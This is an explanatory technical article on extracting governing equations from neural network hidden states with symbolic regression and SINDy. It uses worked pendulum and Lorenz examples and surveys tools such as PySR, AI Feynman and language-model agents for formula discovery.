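# Recovering governing equations from the hidden states of neural networks with symbolic regression and SINDy

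## From hidden activations to a governing equation

A governing equation gives a system's rate of change, or its next value, from its current state. Physicists have mostly found such equations by reasoning, but two families of methods infer them from recorded data. Symbolic regression searches over mathematical expressions for a short one that fits the data, and SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) performs a sparse regression over a fixed list of candidate terms. Researchers first applied both to measurements of physical systems. More recently they have applied them to the internal activations of trained neural networks, which are also numbers that change step by step, hoping to express what the network learned as a formula. This is difficult because a network's internal variables come out of training without labels, whereas a physicist chooses which variables to measure.

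### State, trajectory and vector field

Take a pendulum: a weight on a rigid rod, swinging without friction. Its angle θ alone does not determine what happens next, because the weight may be passing through that angle in either direction, fast or slowly. Add the angular velocity ω and the future follows. The pair (θ, ω) is the pendulum's state, meaning the set of numbers that, together with the law of motion, determines how the system evolves. For a rod of length L under gravity g the law is

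dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ.

These two expressions assign an arrow to every point of the (θ, ω) plane, showing the direction and speed at which the state moves from there. Together, the arrows form the vector field. When the pendulum is released, its state follows the arrows, and the recorded sequence of states is a trajectory. The word also covers a recorded sequence of observations or of a network's internal values. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, write the general case as dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state vector and f is the vector field. If time moves in discrete steps, the law is x(t+1) = F(x(t)), which gives the next state directly. Recovering a governing equation means finding a short formula for f or F from trajectories.

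How short the formula can be depends heavily on the variables. Li and colleagues imagine filming the pendulum, so that the tracking software returns the horizontal and vertical position of the weight and not its angle. For a rod of length 1, with y pointing up from the pivot and primes for rates of change, the law then becomes

x″ = gxy − x(x′² + y′²),  y″ = −gx² − y(x′² + y′²).

The pendulum is the same, but there are now four numbers to track instead of two, which makes the problem harder for a method designed to find short equations.

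### What plays the part of time in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate values, called activations. The hidden state is the vector of these values at one step or layer. A trajectory is a sequence of hidden states, which can be ordered in three ways.

The recurrent network is the closest to the pendulum. It reads its input item by item and carries a hidden state from one step to the next: h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where x(t) is now the input and F is the same function at every step. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained such networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Plots of individual units looked impossible to interpret. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which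 data vary most, to the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In the space of those directions, the state started near the middle, words like "amazing" pushed it one way, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such loop. They pass all positions of a sequence through a stack of layers, so either the positions or the layers can serve as time. Positions are the natural choice when the sequence is a recording of something moving. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that transformers trained on partly observed systems use earlier positions as a delay embedding, a stack of recent measurements that stands in for the unmeasured part of the state (two successive angles of a pendulum give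 its velocity). However, attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, can read from every earlier position, so the hidden vector at one position does not by itself determine the next and need not be a state in the strict sense.

If layers are treated as time steps, the state that evolves is the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its contribution. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write the update as h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ)) and study it in three production-scale language models. Each layer has its own weights, so the function f_ℓ changes at every step, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 steps. The update at one position also depends on other positions through attention. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, follow one position through the layers and treat whatever attention brings in from the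 others as an external input.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested whether one law could describe all layers. They tried the simplest candidate, a single linear map, and fitted it to every layer transition of the model Qwen2.5-3B, separately for each of 57 exam subjects. Given the true hidden state at one layer, the map predicted the next with an average error of about 18%. On the five subjects where they made the comparison, the fitted map had an error of 19.0%, against 24.5% for predicting no change. Much of the map's accuracy therefore comes from how little each layer changes the hidden state. The map explained about 99% of the variance in the middle layers and none at the first.

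### Three laws that are easy to confuse

Suppose a recurrent network has learned to predict a pendulum's next angle almost perfectly from past angles. If someone extracts an equation from the network, what does that equation describe?

It might be the law of the world that produced the data, here the sine law above, which holds whether or not the network exists. It might be the law the hidden states follow, that is, the network's own update F rewritten in a few variables. Or it might be a law that merely predicts the output, reproducing the network's answers from its inputs whatever goes on in between. For small swings sampled at a regular interval Δt there is a very good one:

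next angle = 2 cos(Δt √(g/L)) × present angle − previous angle.

When the formula is fitted to data, the cosine is a single number, and neither gravity nor velocity appears in it. A network that predicts very well might compute this formula, integrate the sine law step by step, or do something that resembles neither. We can't tell which from its predictions alone.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network has learned the governing law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted trajectories well even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of force vectors, the quantity at the centre of Newton's mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them returned laws of gravitation that did not resemble Newton's and differed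 between slices of the data. They compare the model to Kepler, whose ellipses predicted the planets' positions without explaining them. The experiment is good evidence that Newton's law was not readily available in that network. It does not show which law the hidden states follow, because it tested the model's behaviour after further training and did not examine its activations.

Vafa and colleagues were looking for a world model, a learned model of how an environment's state evolves, used for prediction or planning. Their formal definition, however, includes only a set of possible states and a map that assigns each input to one of them, with no law of motion.

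### The general procedure

Work on hidden states tends to follow the same sequence of steps as work on physical data, with one or two additions.

The researcher first runs the trained network on many inputs and stores the hidden vectors in order. Li and colleagues warn that trajectories can lead to the wrong equation if they are too short, too coarsely sampled or started from too narrow a range of conditions. For example, if a pendulum never swings past five degrees, θ and sin θ differ by little more than a tenth of a percent, and no method can reliably choose between them if the data are at all noisy.

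The next step is to reduce the number of variables. The hidden vectors in Qwen2.5-3B have 2,048 entries, which give about 2.1 million candidate constant, linear and quadratic terms. Three variables give only ten. Researchers therefore extract latent coordinates, a small set of variables computed from the hidden states, and write the equation in those (a latent equation). They can get these coordinates from principal components or, more flexibly, from an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses the data to latent coordinates and a decoder that reconstructs the data from them, trained to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Because the encoder can be nonlinear, it often needs fewer coordinates than a linear method, but this flexibility causes a problem later on.

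The next step is to estimate the activations' rates of change, usually by dividing the difference between neighbouring values by the time between them. This method magnifies noise, so a ripple of height 0.01 that oscillates at an angular frequency of 100 adds an error of height 1 to the derivative. Activations, unlike laboratory measurements, carry no sensor noise. When a network moves in discrete steps, one can also fit the next value instead of the derivative.

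The next step is to fit an equation with symbolic regression or SINDy. Some groups first check whether the latent coordinates can predict their own rates of change. *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), a study of neural networks that represent convection in atmospheric models, does this by training an ordinary network, which is much quicker than searching for formulas. It tracks the worst-predicted coordinate as well as the average, because the coordinates drive one another and an error in one could spread to the rest. Checking first seems sensible, since a ten-term formula is unlikely to predict the rates if a flexible network cannot.

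The last step is to test the recovered equation. A one-step check restarts from the true state each time, so errors never build up. The figures from Kayal and Dashti come from this kind of check. A rollout is a harsher test because it starts from a single state and feeds each prediction into the next, so small mistakes compound. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) is unusually explicit that its symbolic step only projects what the network learned onto a few terms, and it does not claim that the network is interpretable. It then tests the resulting equations by forward simulation.

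### Why an equation and not only a probe

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, already have a less demanding tool called a probe, a simple predictor, often linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

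In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present one. A linear probe read the energy from the hidden layer perfectly (R² = 1.00, where 1 means that the probe explains all the variation). They then overwrote the hidden layer's component along the probe's direction with the value from a different state and ran the rest of the network. The swapped-in energy had almost no correlation with the shift in the prediction (−0.01). On the same frozen hidden layer, the correlation was +0.97 for a readout of the swing's turning point, which the energy determines. Liao and Cao note that overwriting one direction leaves any duplicate copies in place, so the method can understate how much a network uses a quantity, but the perfect probe score still did not show that the network used the energy to predict the next state.

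A probe also tests for only one quantity at a time, and the experimenter has to think of that quantity first. An equation describes how the quantities affect one another, and it makes predictions from untried starting points, so an experimenter can test it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) show the appeal with a small example in *Opening the AI black box*. The hidden states of a recurrent network trained to add strings of bits fell into four tight clusters, which they interpreted as two bits, the output and the carry. From such clusters, their method writes a short Python program that a person can read and verify. *SymTorch* (2026) describes a more practical use, replacing blocks of a language model with formulas to make it run faster.

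Like a probe, a formula fitted to recorded activations may still describe values that don't affect the network's output. Testing whether they do requires intervening on the activations.

### From measured variables to unknown ones

A governing equation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only that equation, or only that equation up to a named class of transformations. If it is not identifiable, two people can extract different equations from the same network that both fit perfectly, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help choose between them.

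The first methods worked on systems whose variables had been measured, such as a pendulum's angle and velocity, so only the formula was missing. The problem is harder but still manageable when one variable is hidden. *Discovering Sparse Interpretable Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2021) reconstructs one unmeasured variable from nine neighbouring snapshots of the visible ones. It recovers the right equations for an affine transformation of the true variable w, meaning aw + b with unknown constants a and b. The two could be aligned afterwards because the system was simulated and w was known. When the data are video frames or hidden states, every variable is unknown, and even a correct equation may be hard to interpret. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) gives the example of a spreading bell curve, for which existing methods may return a latent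 coordinate Z that changes at a rate proportional to −Z². The law is right, but only someone who already understands diffusion would recognise Z as one over the variance. In a recurrent network, the hidden coordinates may not even be unique. Michaud and colleagues show that when the update is affine, any invertible matrix can mix these coordinates without changing any output, as long as the weights are adjusted to match.

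## Symbolic regression, a search over whole formulas (from 1992)

Ordinary regression starts with a chosen formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. John Koza made the idea widely known with *Genetic Programming* (1992), a book on evolving computer programs through a process modelled on natural selection, and many of today's tools still work in roughly the same way. The program searches for an expression that calculates one variable's rate of change from the measured states, then repeats the search for each of the other variables.

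### Trees, mutations and constants

Most programs store formulas as trees so that they can alter them at random without producing nonsense. Each operation is a node, the branches below it are its inputs, and the leaves are variables and constants. The expression c·sin θ has a multiplication at the top. One branch is the constant c, and the other is a sine whose own branch is θ. This tree has four nodes, counting the leaves, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's length. Replacing any branch with another still gives a valid formula.

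Genetic programming begins with a population of random trees, often a few hundred. It fits the constants in each tree and computes the tree's error on the data. It then selects parents, typically by drawing a handful of trees at random and keeping the one with the lowest error. New trees are copies of the parents with changes. A mutation alters one place in a tree, for example by turning a plus into a times or replacing a leaf with a new branch. A crossover copies a branch from one parent and puts it into another. The new trees replace some of the existing ones, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

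A frictionless pendulum with g/L = 9.8 illustrates one step of the search. At angles of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 radians, its angular acceleration is −4.70, −8.25, −9.78 and −8.91. Suppose the population contains the tree c·θ, whose best constant, c = −5.74, gives a mean squared error of 4.40. A mutation then puts a sine above the leaf θ, producing c·sin θ, which is the right form. With the old constant, however, its error is 11.3, so selection would probably discard it. Refitting the constant gives c = −9.8 and reduces the error to zero. If the mutation had inserted a cosine instead, the error would have been 60 even with the best constant. Crossover could have reached the same formula by taking the branch sin θ from another tree, such as ω + sin θ.

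A search that handles constants badly can generate the right formula but score it poorly because its constants are wrong. Koza's programs had to build their constants from random numbers. Modern programs usually tune them with a numerical optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the constants in the direction that reduces the error. This helps a great deal but can still fail, because in an expression like sin(kθ) the error can have many local minima as k varies, and the optimiser may settle in the wrong one.

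### Error against length

A search that only minimised error would keep growing its formulas. Each extra constant lowers the error on the fitted data a little, even when all it captures is noise. Most programs therefore keep the best formula found at each length and discard any formula that is both longer and less accurate than another. What remains is the Pareto front. With the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine, the front for the pendulum data is this:

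| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.91 | 3.73 |
| 3 | −6.66 − θ | 2.27 |
| 4 | −9.8 sin θ | 0 |

The tree c·θ from the example is missing because a plain constant is shorter and also fits these four points better.

People usually choose a formula from the front by looking for the length at which the error suddenly drops. The program PySR scores each formula by the fall in the logarithm of the error per added node, and by default picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. If the noise were small enough to leave an error of 0.01 in the last row, that row would score 5.4 and the row above it 0.25. If the noise had a variance of 2, the last step would reduce the error only from about 4.3 to 2, and the last row's score would fall to about 0.8.

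Researchers also use their own judgment to choose between formulas. In *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025) sometimes chose a simpler formula over the most accurate one because it was easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but it means a published formula can reflect the researcher's taste as well as the data.

### Schmidt and Lipson's conservation laws

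*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) is the best-known early demonstration. They used motion-tracking software to record equipment from undergraduate physics courses: one mass and two masses on springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, which moves chaotically at high energy). They calculated velocities and accelerations from the positions. They mainly searched for conserved quantities such as energy, which are harder to search for than rates of change because the data has no column of values to fit.

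It is far too easy to find something that stays constant. The expression sin²θ + cos²θ always equals 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) hardly moves whatever the pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a candidate by whether it predicted how the variables change relative to one another. Take the pendulum's energy, f = ½ω² − (g/L) cos θ. If f stays constant, any small change in θ has to be offset by a change in ω:

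(g/L) sin θ dθ + ω dω = 0,  so  dω/dθ = −(g/L) sin θ / ω.

The right-hand side comes from the candidate's derivatives, and the left-hand side can be estimated from neighbouring measurements. For the true energy, the two sides agree along the whole trajectory. For sin²θ + cos²θ, both derivatives are zero, so there is no ratio to compare. The expression 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) is exactly constant only if θ is constant, but θ changes in the data.

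The laws the search found depended on which variables and recordings it was given. Given only the pendulum's position, it returned the equation of a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found the equations of motion of the pendulum and the single mass on springs. From chaotic, high-energy motion of the double pendulum alone, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true at speeds where gravity has little effect. From slow swings it returned small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law only when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two sets of data.

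They also removed sine and cosine from the permitted operations. The search then described the pendulum by ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴, replacing the cosine with the first terms of its power series. A search used to read formulas out of a network can likewise return a short, accurate and plausible formula even when it lacks the right operation.

For each system, the program produced about ten formulas along the front, and Schmidt and Lipson picked one by inspection. In all their experiments, the formula at the sudden drop was an exact physical law. On 32 processor cores, the search took from a few minutes for the simplest oscillator to 30 hours or more for the double pendulum. Starting the double-pendulum search with terms from the simpler systems' laws cut the time to seven or eight hours.

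Their claim to have done this "without any prior knowledge about physics" did not go unchallenged. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, showed that the score as printed for systems with more than two variables cannot tell candidates apart. For a pair of variables x and y it uses two derivatives taken along the trajectory:

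δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy),  δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

The first equals the second multiplied by dx/dy, so their ratio is always dx/dy. The score compares the ratio with that same number, so every candidate scores perfectly. On Schmidt and Lipson's own oscillator data, the printed score was indeed flat.

Because the search did find laws, Hillar and Sommer suppose that the program used ordinary partial derivatives. For a position x and its velocity y, a good candidate f must then satisfy ẏ ∂f/∂y + y ∂f/∂x = 0 (a dot marks a rate of change). They point out that this condition follows from Hamilton's equations of mechanics, so the score has physics built in. Their criticism seems too harsh for a single pendulum, where the condition only states that f does not change over time. It is fairer for larger systems, where the condition must hold for one position and its velocity alone, which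 is not true of every conserved quantity. *Science* rejected their comment. The criticism undercuts the claim that the recovered laws came from the data alone, though it does not make the laws wrong.

### What AI Feynman and PySR changed

Genetic programming treats the unknown function as a black box and guesses formulas for it. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) first examined the function to break the problem into smaller ones. Their program uses the variables' units to combine the variables into fewer, dimensionless ones. It then tries polynomials and an exhaustive list of short expressions. If these fail, it trains a neural network on the data. The program uses this network to estimate the unknown function at points where there are no measurements, without interpreting the network itself.

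That makes it possible to run small experiments. If adding the same amount to two inputs leaves the output unchanged, the function depends only on their difference, so one variable can replace two. Other tests check whether the function splits into a sum or product of parts with no variables in common. Newton's law for the force between two bodies has nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The force depends on the coordinates only through three differences, which leaves six inputs, and the masses then separate from the distance as factors. Udrescu and Tegmark report that the program recovered all 100 equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Eureqa, a commercial program that grew out of Schmidt and Lipson's work, recovered 71. On a harder set of 20 equations, their program recovered 90% and Eureqa 15%.

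This approach suits physics equations unusually well, but hidden activations have no units, so its first step can't be applied to them. The symmetry tests may also fail. If a network stores mixtures of the natural variables, a function that depended on the difference of two of those variables may no longer depend on the difference of any two coordinates.

PySR, described by Miles Cranmer in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), went back to genetic programming and made it fast, free and easy to adapt. Cranmer had earlier helped to extract formulas from the messages that graph networks pass between their nodes. PySR evolves several populations in parallel and occasionally moves members between them. Within each population, it repeatedly evolves the trees, simplifies them algebraically and optimises their constants. A new tree replaces the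 oldest member, not the worst, which stops an early success from taking over. PySR also penalises formulas whose length has become too common, so the search keeps exploring both short and long ones.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, runs PySR as a baseline with 15 populations of 33 trees, 125 iterations of 550 cycles each, ten permitted operators and at most 30 nodes per tree. PySR introduced no new principle, but it let scientists add an operator, forbid a sine inside a sine, or run the search on many cores without first writing a search program.

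### Why the search is hard

The number of possible formulas grows very fast with length. With only the four arithmetic operations, two variables and one constant, there are 36 expression trees with a single operation, about 31 million with five and about 3 × 10¹⁵ with ten. Many of these are the same formula written differently, but the number still grows very fast after duplicates are removed. With ten variables instead of two, the count for ten operations is about 1.6 million times larger.

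The proof in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) makes it unlikely that any fast method can always find the best formula. Such a method would lead to fast exact methods for a huge class of other problems, such as scheduling and routing, and most computer scientists believe none exist. For example, suppose addition is the only operation and there is a single data point. Finding a formula then means finding inputs that add up exactly to the target, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, which may not include the laws people care about. It does mean that a failed search generally can't rule out a short formula.

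Adding input variables also makes the search harder in practice. The crystal sheet that Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin studied has 192 atoms and so 576 coordinates, far too many to search over. They therefore assumed that the energy is a sum of contributions from pairs of defects, each depending only on the distance between the two. That left one variable, which the search handled easily, but the search did not test the assumed pairwise form.

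Noise makes the search slower and less certain. Schmidt and Lipson found that searching noiseless simulations of the two-mass track and the double pendulum took about a tenth of the computation needed for the real recordings.

One option is to restrict the search to a fixed list of candidate terms. *LegoSR* (2026), which presents a toolkit with one interface for seven equation-finding methods, states that regression on such a list is efficient if the list is suitable, whereas methods that build expressions can find structures that are not on the list.

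### Recovery rates, and language models that propose formulas

Measuring how often a method recovers the right formula requires problems with known answers and a check for algebraic equivalence, since x(y + 1) and xy + x should count as the same. Low error is a weaker standard. Cava Lab's *SRBench*, the field's longest-running comparison, compares methods on the length of their formulas as well as their accuracy. Its 2025 edition covers 25 methods, and Imai Aldeia and colleagues found that none was best on all datasets.

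Language models created a new problem for such tests, because their training text includes physics textbooks. A model can reproduce the formula for the force on a charge in a magnetic field without using the data in the problem. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench* to make memorized formulas less useful. One part, LSR-Transform, solves known physics equations for a different variable, which often gives an unfamiliar expression. The other, LSR-Synth, adds invented terms to known scientific models. When the benchmark appeared, the best system recovered the exact formula in 31.5% of the LSR-Transform problems.

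Recitation aside, language models can use the meaning of the variables to propose plausible formulas, which random mutation can't do. A model told that a variable is a temperature, for example, may try an exponential early on. Systems differ in how much of the search they give to the language model. LaSR adds one to PySR's evolutionary search, and in the runs listed in *L2G-SR* (2026) the model supplied 1,000 candidates per problem, against more than 453,000 from random mutation. LLM-SR takes all its candidates from the language model, also 1,000 per problem in those runs, and fits the constants with a numerical optimiser. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) keeps PySR's algorithm unchanged and uses language-model agents to choose the variables and operators it may use and the formulas it starts from.

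Newer systems give the model tools and let it run the investigation. In *SR-Scientist*, Xia and colleagues (2026) equip an agent with a code interpreter for analysing data and testing equations. According to *AgenticEvolve*, the agent works for 40 rounds of up to 25 messages each, with an error target that gets stricter and the three best candidates carried forward. Xia and colleagues report gains of 6 to 35 percentage points over earlier methods. Some agents divide the work among roles. *A-SR* (2026), for example, uses a generator, an analyst, a simplifier and a reviewer. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered an equivalent formula on all six LSR-Transform problems it reports, each in about 6 to 16 minutes, but the problems were selected, so these results can't be used to estimate a recovery rate.

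The highest figures so far belong to SRHarness, from a group at Tsinghua University. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an October article in the Chinese technology outlet known in English as Synced, SRHarness prescribes no search strategy of its own. It gives an agent standard tools for fitting and searching, a lasting record of candidate formulas with the evidence for each, and a way to branch, restart or stop a line of search. Running on the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, it recovered 93.69% of the LSR-Transform formulas, against 62.16% for SR-Scientist. These are the developers' own measurements. (The same group's MechBench tests whether agents also find the mechanism behind a formula.)

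A second test is more relevant to hidden states because it removed the scientific background and variable names, leaving the agent with unlabeled columns of numbers, like activations. SRHarness then recovered 72.97%, SR-Scientist 39.64%, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, 20.72% when run on the same model. A good part of the headline rate therefore came from knowing what the variables meant. Even so, 73% on unnamed variables is a strong result if it holds up, and more than reciting textbook formulas would explain. The task is still much easier than recovering equations from a network's hidden states, because the columns are the right variables and there are only a few of them.

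It is less clear how much the harness contributed. With the stronger model GPT-5.5, Codex reached 68.47% on the same unnamed problems, close to SRHarness on its cheaper model. The group also tested the system with parts removed. In one test, leaving the agent with only a code executor lowered the recovery rate from 79.28% to 67.57%. But the starting rate was 79.28% in one case and 74.47% in others, compared with 72.97% in the main result, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

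The group's figures for LSR-Synth look similar but measure numerical accuracy on data outside the training distribution. With the newer DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, SRHarness scored 92.41%, close to Codex running on GPT-6 Astra. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) similarly scores formulas for 129 LSR-Synth problems on inputs beyond the training range, after refitting the constants. Extrapolation is a harder test than fitting the original points and catches many false formulas, but a close approximation like the pendulum's fourth-power law could pass if the new range were not much wider than the old one.

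## SINDy, a sparse regression over candidate terms (from 2016)

SINDy fixes a list of permitted terms in advance instead of searching over whole formulas. The equation is then a weighted sum of those terms, and only the weights are unknown. Most of them should be zero. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced the method in *Discovering governing equations from data*, a preprint that became a journal paper the following year. According to *Weak SINDy* (Messenger and Bortz, 2020), a 2011 paper on predicting catastrophes was the first to pose the problem as a sparse regression on candidate functions.

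### The library and its coefficients

Suppose a system has n state variables, recorded at m times. The measurements form a matrix X with one row per time and one column per variable, and the estimated rates of change form a second matrix Ẋ of the same shape. The researcher picks p candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and sin x, and evaluates each one at every recorded state. The results fill the library matrix Θ(X), which has m rows and p columns. The model is

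Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ,

where Ξ is a p-by-n matrix of coefficients. Each column of Ξ is the equation for one variable, and a zero in it means that the term in that row is absent from the equation.

The terms can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because their coefficients still enter linearly and ordinary linear regression can fit them. It can't fit unknown constants inside a term, such as k in sin(kx). The library has to list sin x, sin 2x and so on as separate terms, with no guarantee that any of them is right.

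Brunton and colleagues assume that Ξ is sparse, because many physical laws have only a few terms. Without that assumption, least squares would give nearly every term some weight. Testing every subset of terms is infeasible, since a library of 56 terms has about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets for each equation.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the next states replace the rates of change on the left-hand side. This version suits recurrent networks most directly. Brunton and colleagues tested it on the logistic map, x(k+1) = μx(k)(1 − x(k)), a standard example of chaos, adding a random disturbance at every step. They recorded the map at ten values of μ and treated μ as an extra variable. The regression kept only μx and μx², with coefficients 0.9993 and −0.9989.

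### Sequentially thresholded least squares

The original algorithm takes about ten lines of code:

1. Fit all p terms by ordinary least squares, which finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error.
2. Set to zero every coefficient whose size is below a threshold λ.
3. For each variable, fit again using only the terms that remain in its equation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more coefficients fall below λ. (The published code simply repeats them ten times.)

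The refit in step 3 matters because removing one term changes the best coefficients for the others. The algorithm is greedy. It never restores a term it has removed, so it can't undo an early mistake. Messenger and Bortz cite a proof that it converges to a local minimum, meaning an answer that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall.

Take a system whose true law is dx/dt = 2x − x². At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the noisy rates are 0.05, 0.97, 0.02 and −3.02. The library is 1, x and x², with coefficients a, b and c, so its four rows are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9). Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives three equations:

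4a + 6b + 14c = −1.98
6a + 14b + 36c = −8.05
14a + 36b + 98c = −26.13

Their solution is a = 0.039, b = 1.954 and c = −0.990. With a threshold of 0.1, the constant goes. The refit then has only two unknowns:

14b + 36c = −8.05
36b + 98c = −26.13

This gives b = 1.997 and c = −1.000. Both are above the threshold, so the algorithm stops at dx/dt = 1.997x − 1.000x².

| | 1 | x | x² | Sum of squared errors |
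|---|---|---|---|---|
| True law | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.0042 |
| First fit | 0.039 | 1.954 | −0.990 | 0.0024 |
| After thresholding | 0 | 1.997 | −1.000 | 0.0040 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.074 | 1.739 | −0.915 | 0.028 |

The first fit has the smallest error but the wrong terms. Thresholding increases the error slightly but brings all three coefficients closer to their true values.

The last row of the table comes from the LASSO, the usual method for sparse regression in statistics. It minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 penalty). This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Brunton and colleagues say that the LASSO works well with noisy rates but can require a lot of computation on very large data sets, and they offer thresholding as an alternative that requires less.

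On these four points the LASSO also does worse. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of x and x², and the constant grows to make up part of the lost accuracy. As λ increases further, the constant keeps growing, and x, which belongs in the law, is the first term to vanish. Scaling the columns to equal length beforehand doesn't change which term vanishes first. Thresholding leaves the surviving coefficients at their full least-squares values, which is an advantage when the coefficients have a physical meaning.

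The example also shows how the greedy procedure can wrongly remove a term. With a threshold of 0.995, the first pass would remove both the constant and x², whose coefficient is −0.990 at that point. If only the constant were removed, refitting would change the coefficient of x² to −1.0003, and the term would stay. With both gone, refitting would give x a coefficient of −0.575, so it would be removed too, leaving dx/dt = 0.

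### The Lorenz experiment

The best-known test in the original paper uses the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = σ(y − x),  dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − βz.

With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the motion is chaotic, but trajectories settle onto a bounded, butterfly-shaped set of states called an attractor. The equations have seven terms when multiplied out.

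Brunton and colleagues simulated one trajectory from t = 0 to t = 100 and sampled it every 0.001, giving 100,000 samples. Their library held all 56 products of x, y and z up to fifth order, so the regression had to fit 168 coefficients, 161 of which should have been zero. They added Gaussian noise to the rates of change, with a variance η between 0.0001 and 10. At η = 1 the algorithm kept exactly the seven correct terms and estimated the coefficients 28 and −10 as 27.998 and −9.9996. They report that the equations kept the correct form even at η = 10. When the noise was too high, wrong terms appeared before the coefficients became very inaccurate.

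Because the system is chaotic, even a tiny coefficient error eventually sends the simulated trajectory away from the true one. Brunton and colleagues therefore judged the model by whether it reproduced the attractor, and it did. This test is sensible for a chaotic system, though weaker than requiring the model to predict a particular trajectory.

The noise in this experiment was fairly harmless. It affected only the rates of change, while the library was built from the exact states, and independent errors largely average out over 100,000 samples. Real measurement noise also affects the states. Brunton and colleagues added noise to the states in another test, on a simple oscillator model called the Hopf normal form, and used a smoothing method to calculate the derivatives. The algorithm again chose the right terms, but the cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%.

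### Noisy derivatives and the weak form

Differentiation magnifies fast noise, and the weak form of SINDy avoids it. Choose a test function φ(t), a smooth bump that is zero at both ends of a time interval from a to b. Multiply dx/dt = f(x) by φ and integrate by parts:

−∫ φ′(t) x(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) f(x(t)) dt.

The derivative now applies to φ, which the researcher chose and can differentiate exactly. Replacing f with a weighted sum of library terms turns the right-hand side into a weighted sum of integrals, which can be computed directly from the data. Each bump therefore gives one linear equation for the coefficients. A few hundred bumps at different times give enough equations for a regression, and thresholding then works as before.

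Messenger and Bortz tested this with noise in the states. The noise was 10% of the signal's typical size for the Lorenz system and two nonlinear oscillators (Duffing and Van der Pol), and 5% for a predator–prey model. The library contained all polynomials up to degree five. In every case the regression kept the right terms, with a relative error in the coefficients below 1%. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than the original Lorenz experiment, but they set the threshold to a quarter of the smallest true coefficient, which someone with an unknown system can't do. They left how to choose the threshold for later work.

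Accurate coefficients also did not guarantee an accurate simulation. The recovered Van der Pol equation had a coefficient error of 0.8%, but its simulated oscillation was slightly too fast, so it drifted away from the true trajectory. The overall difference between the two trajectories was 56%.

Integration can't remove the noise inside the library terms. If a measurement is x + ε, where ε averages to zero with variance s², then its square averages to x² + s², not x². Averaging over more data doesn't remove that bias, as Messenger and Bortz acknowledge.

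### Thresholds depend on units

Thresholding treats small coefficients as unimportant, but the size of a coefficient depends on the units. In the worked example, measure the same quantity in hundredths, so that u = 100x. The first fit becomes

du/dt = 3.9 + 1.954u − 0.0099u².

A threshold of 0.1 now keeps the false constant and deletes the true quadratic term. The refit gives du/dt = 103 − 1.016u, which settles at about 101, whereas the real system settles at 200.

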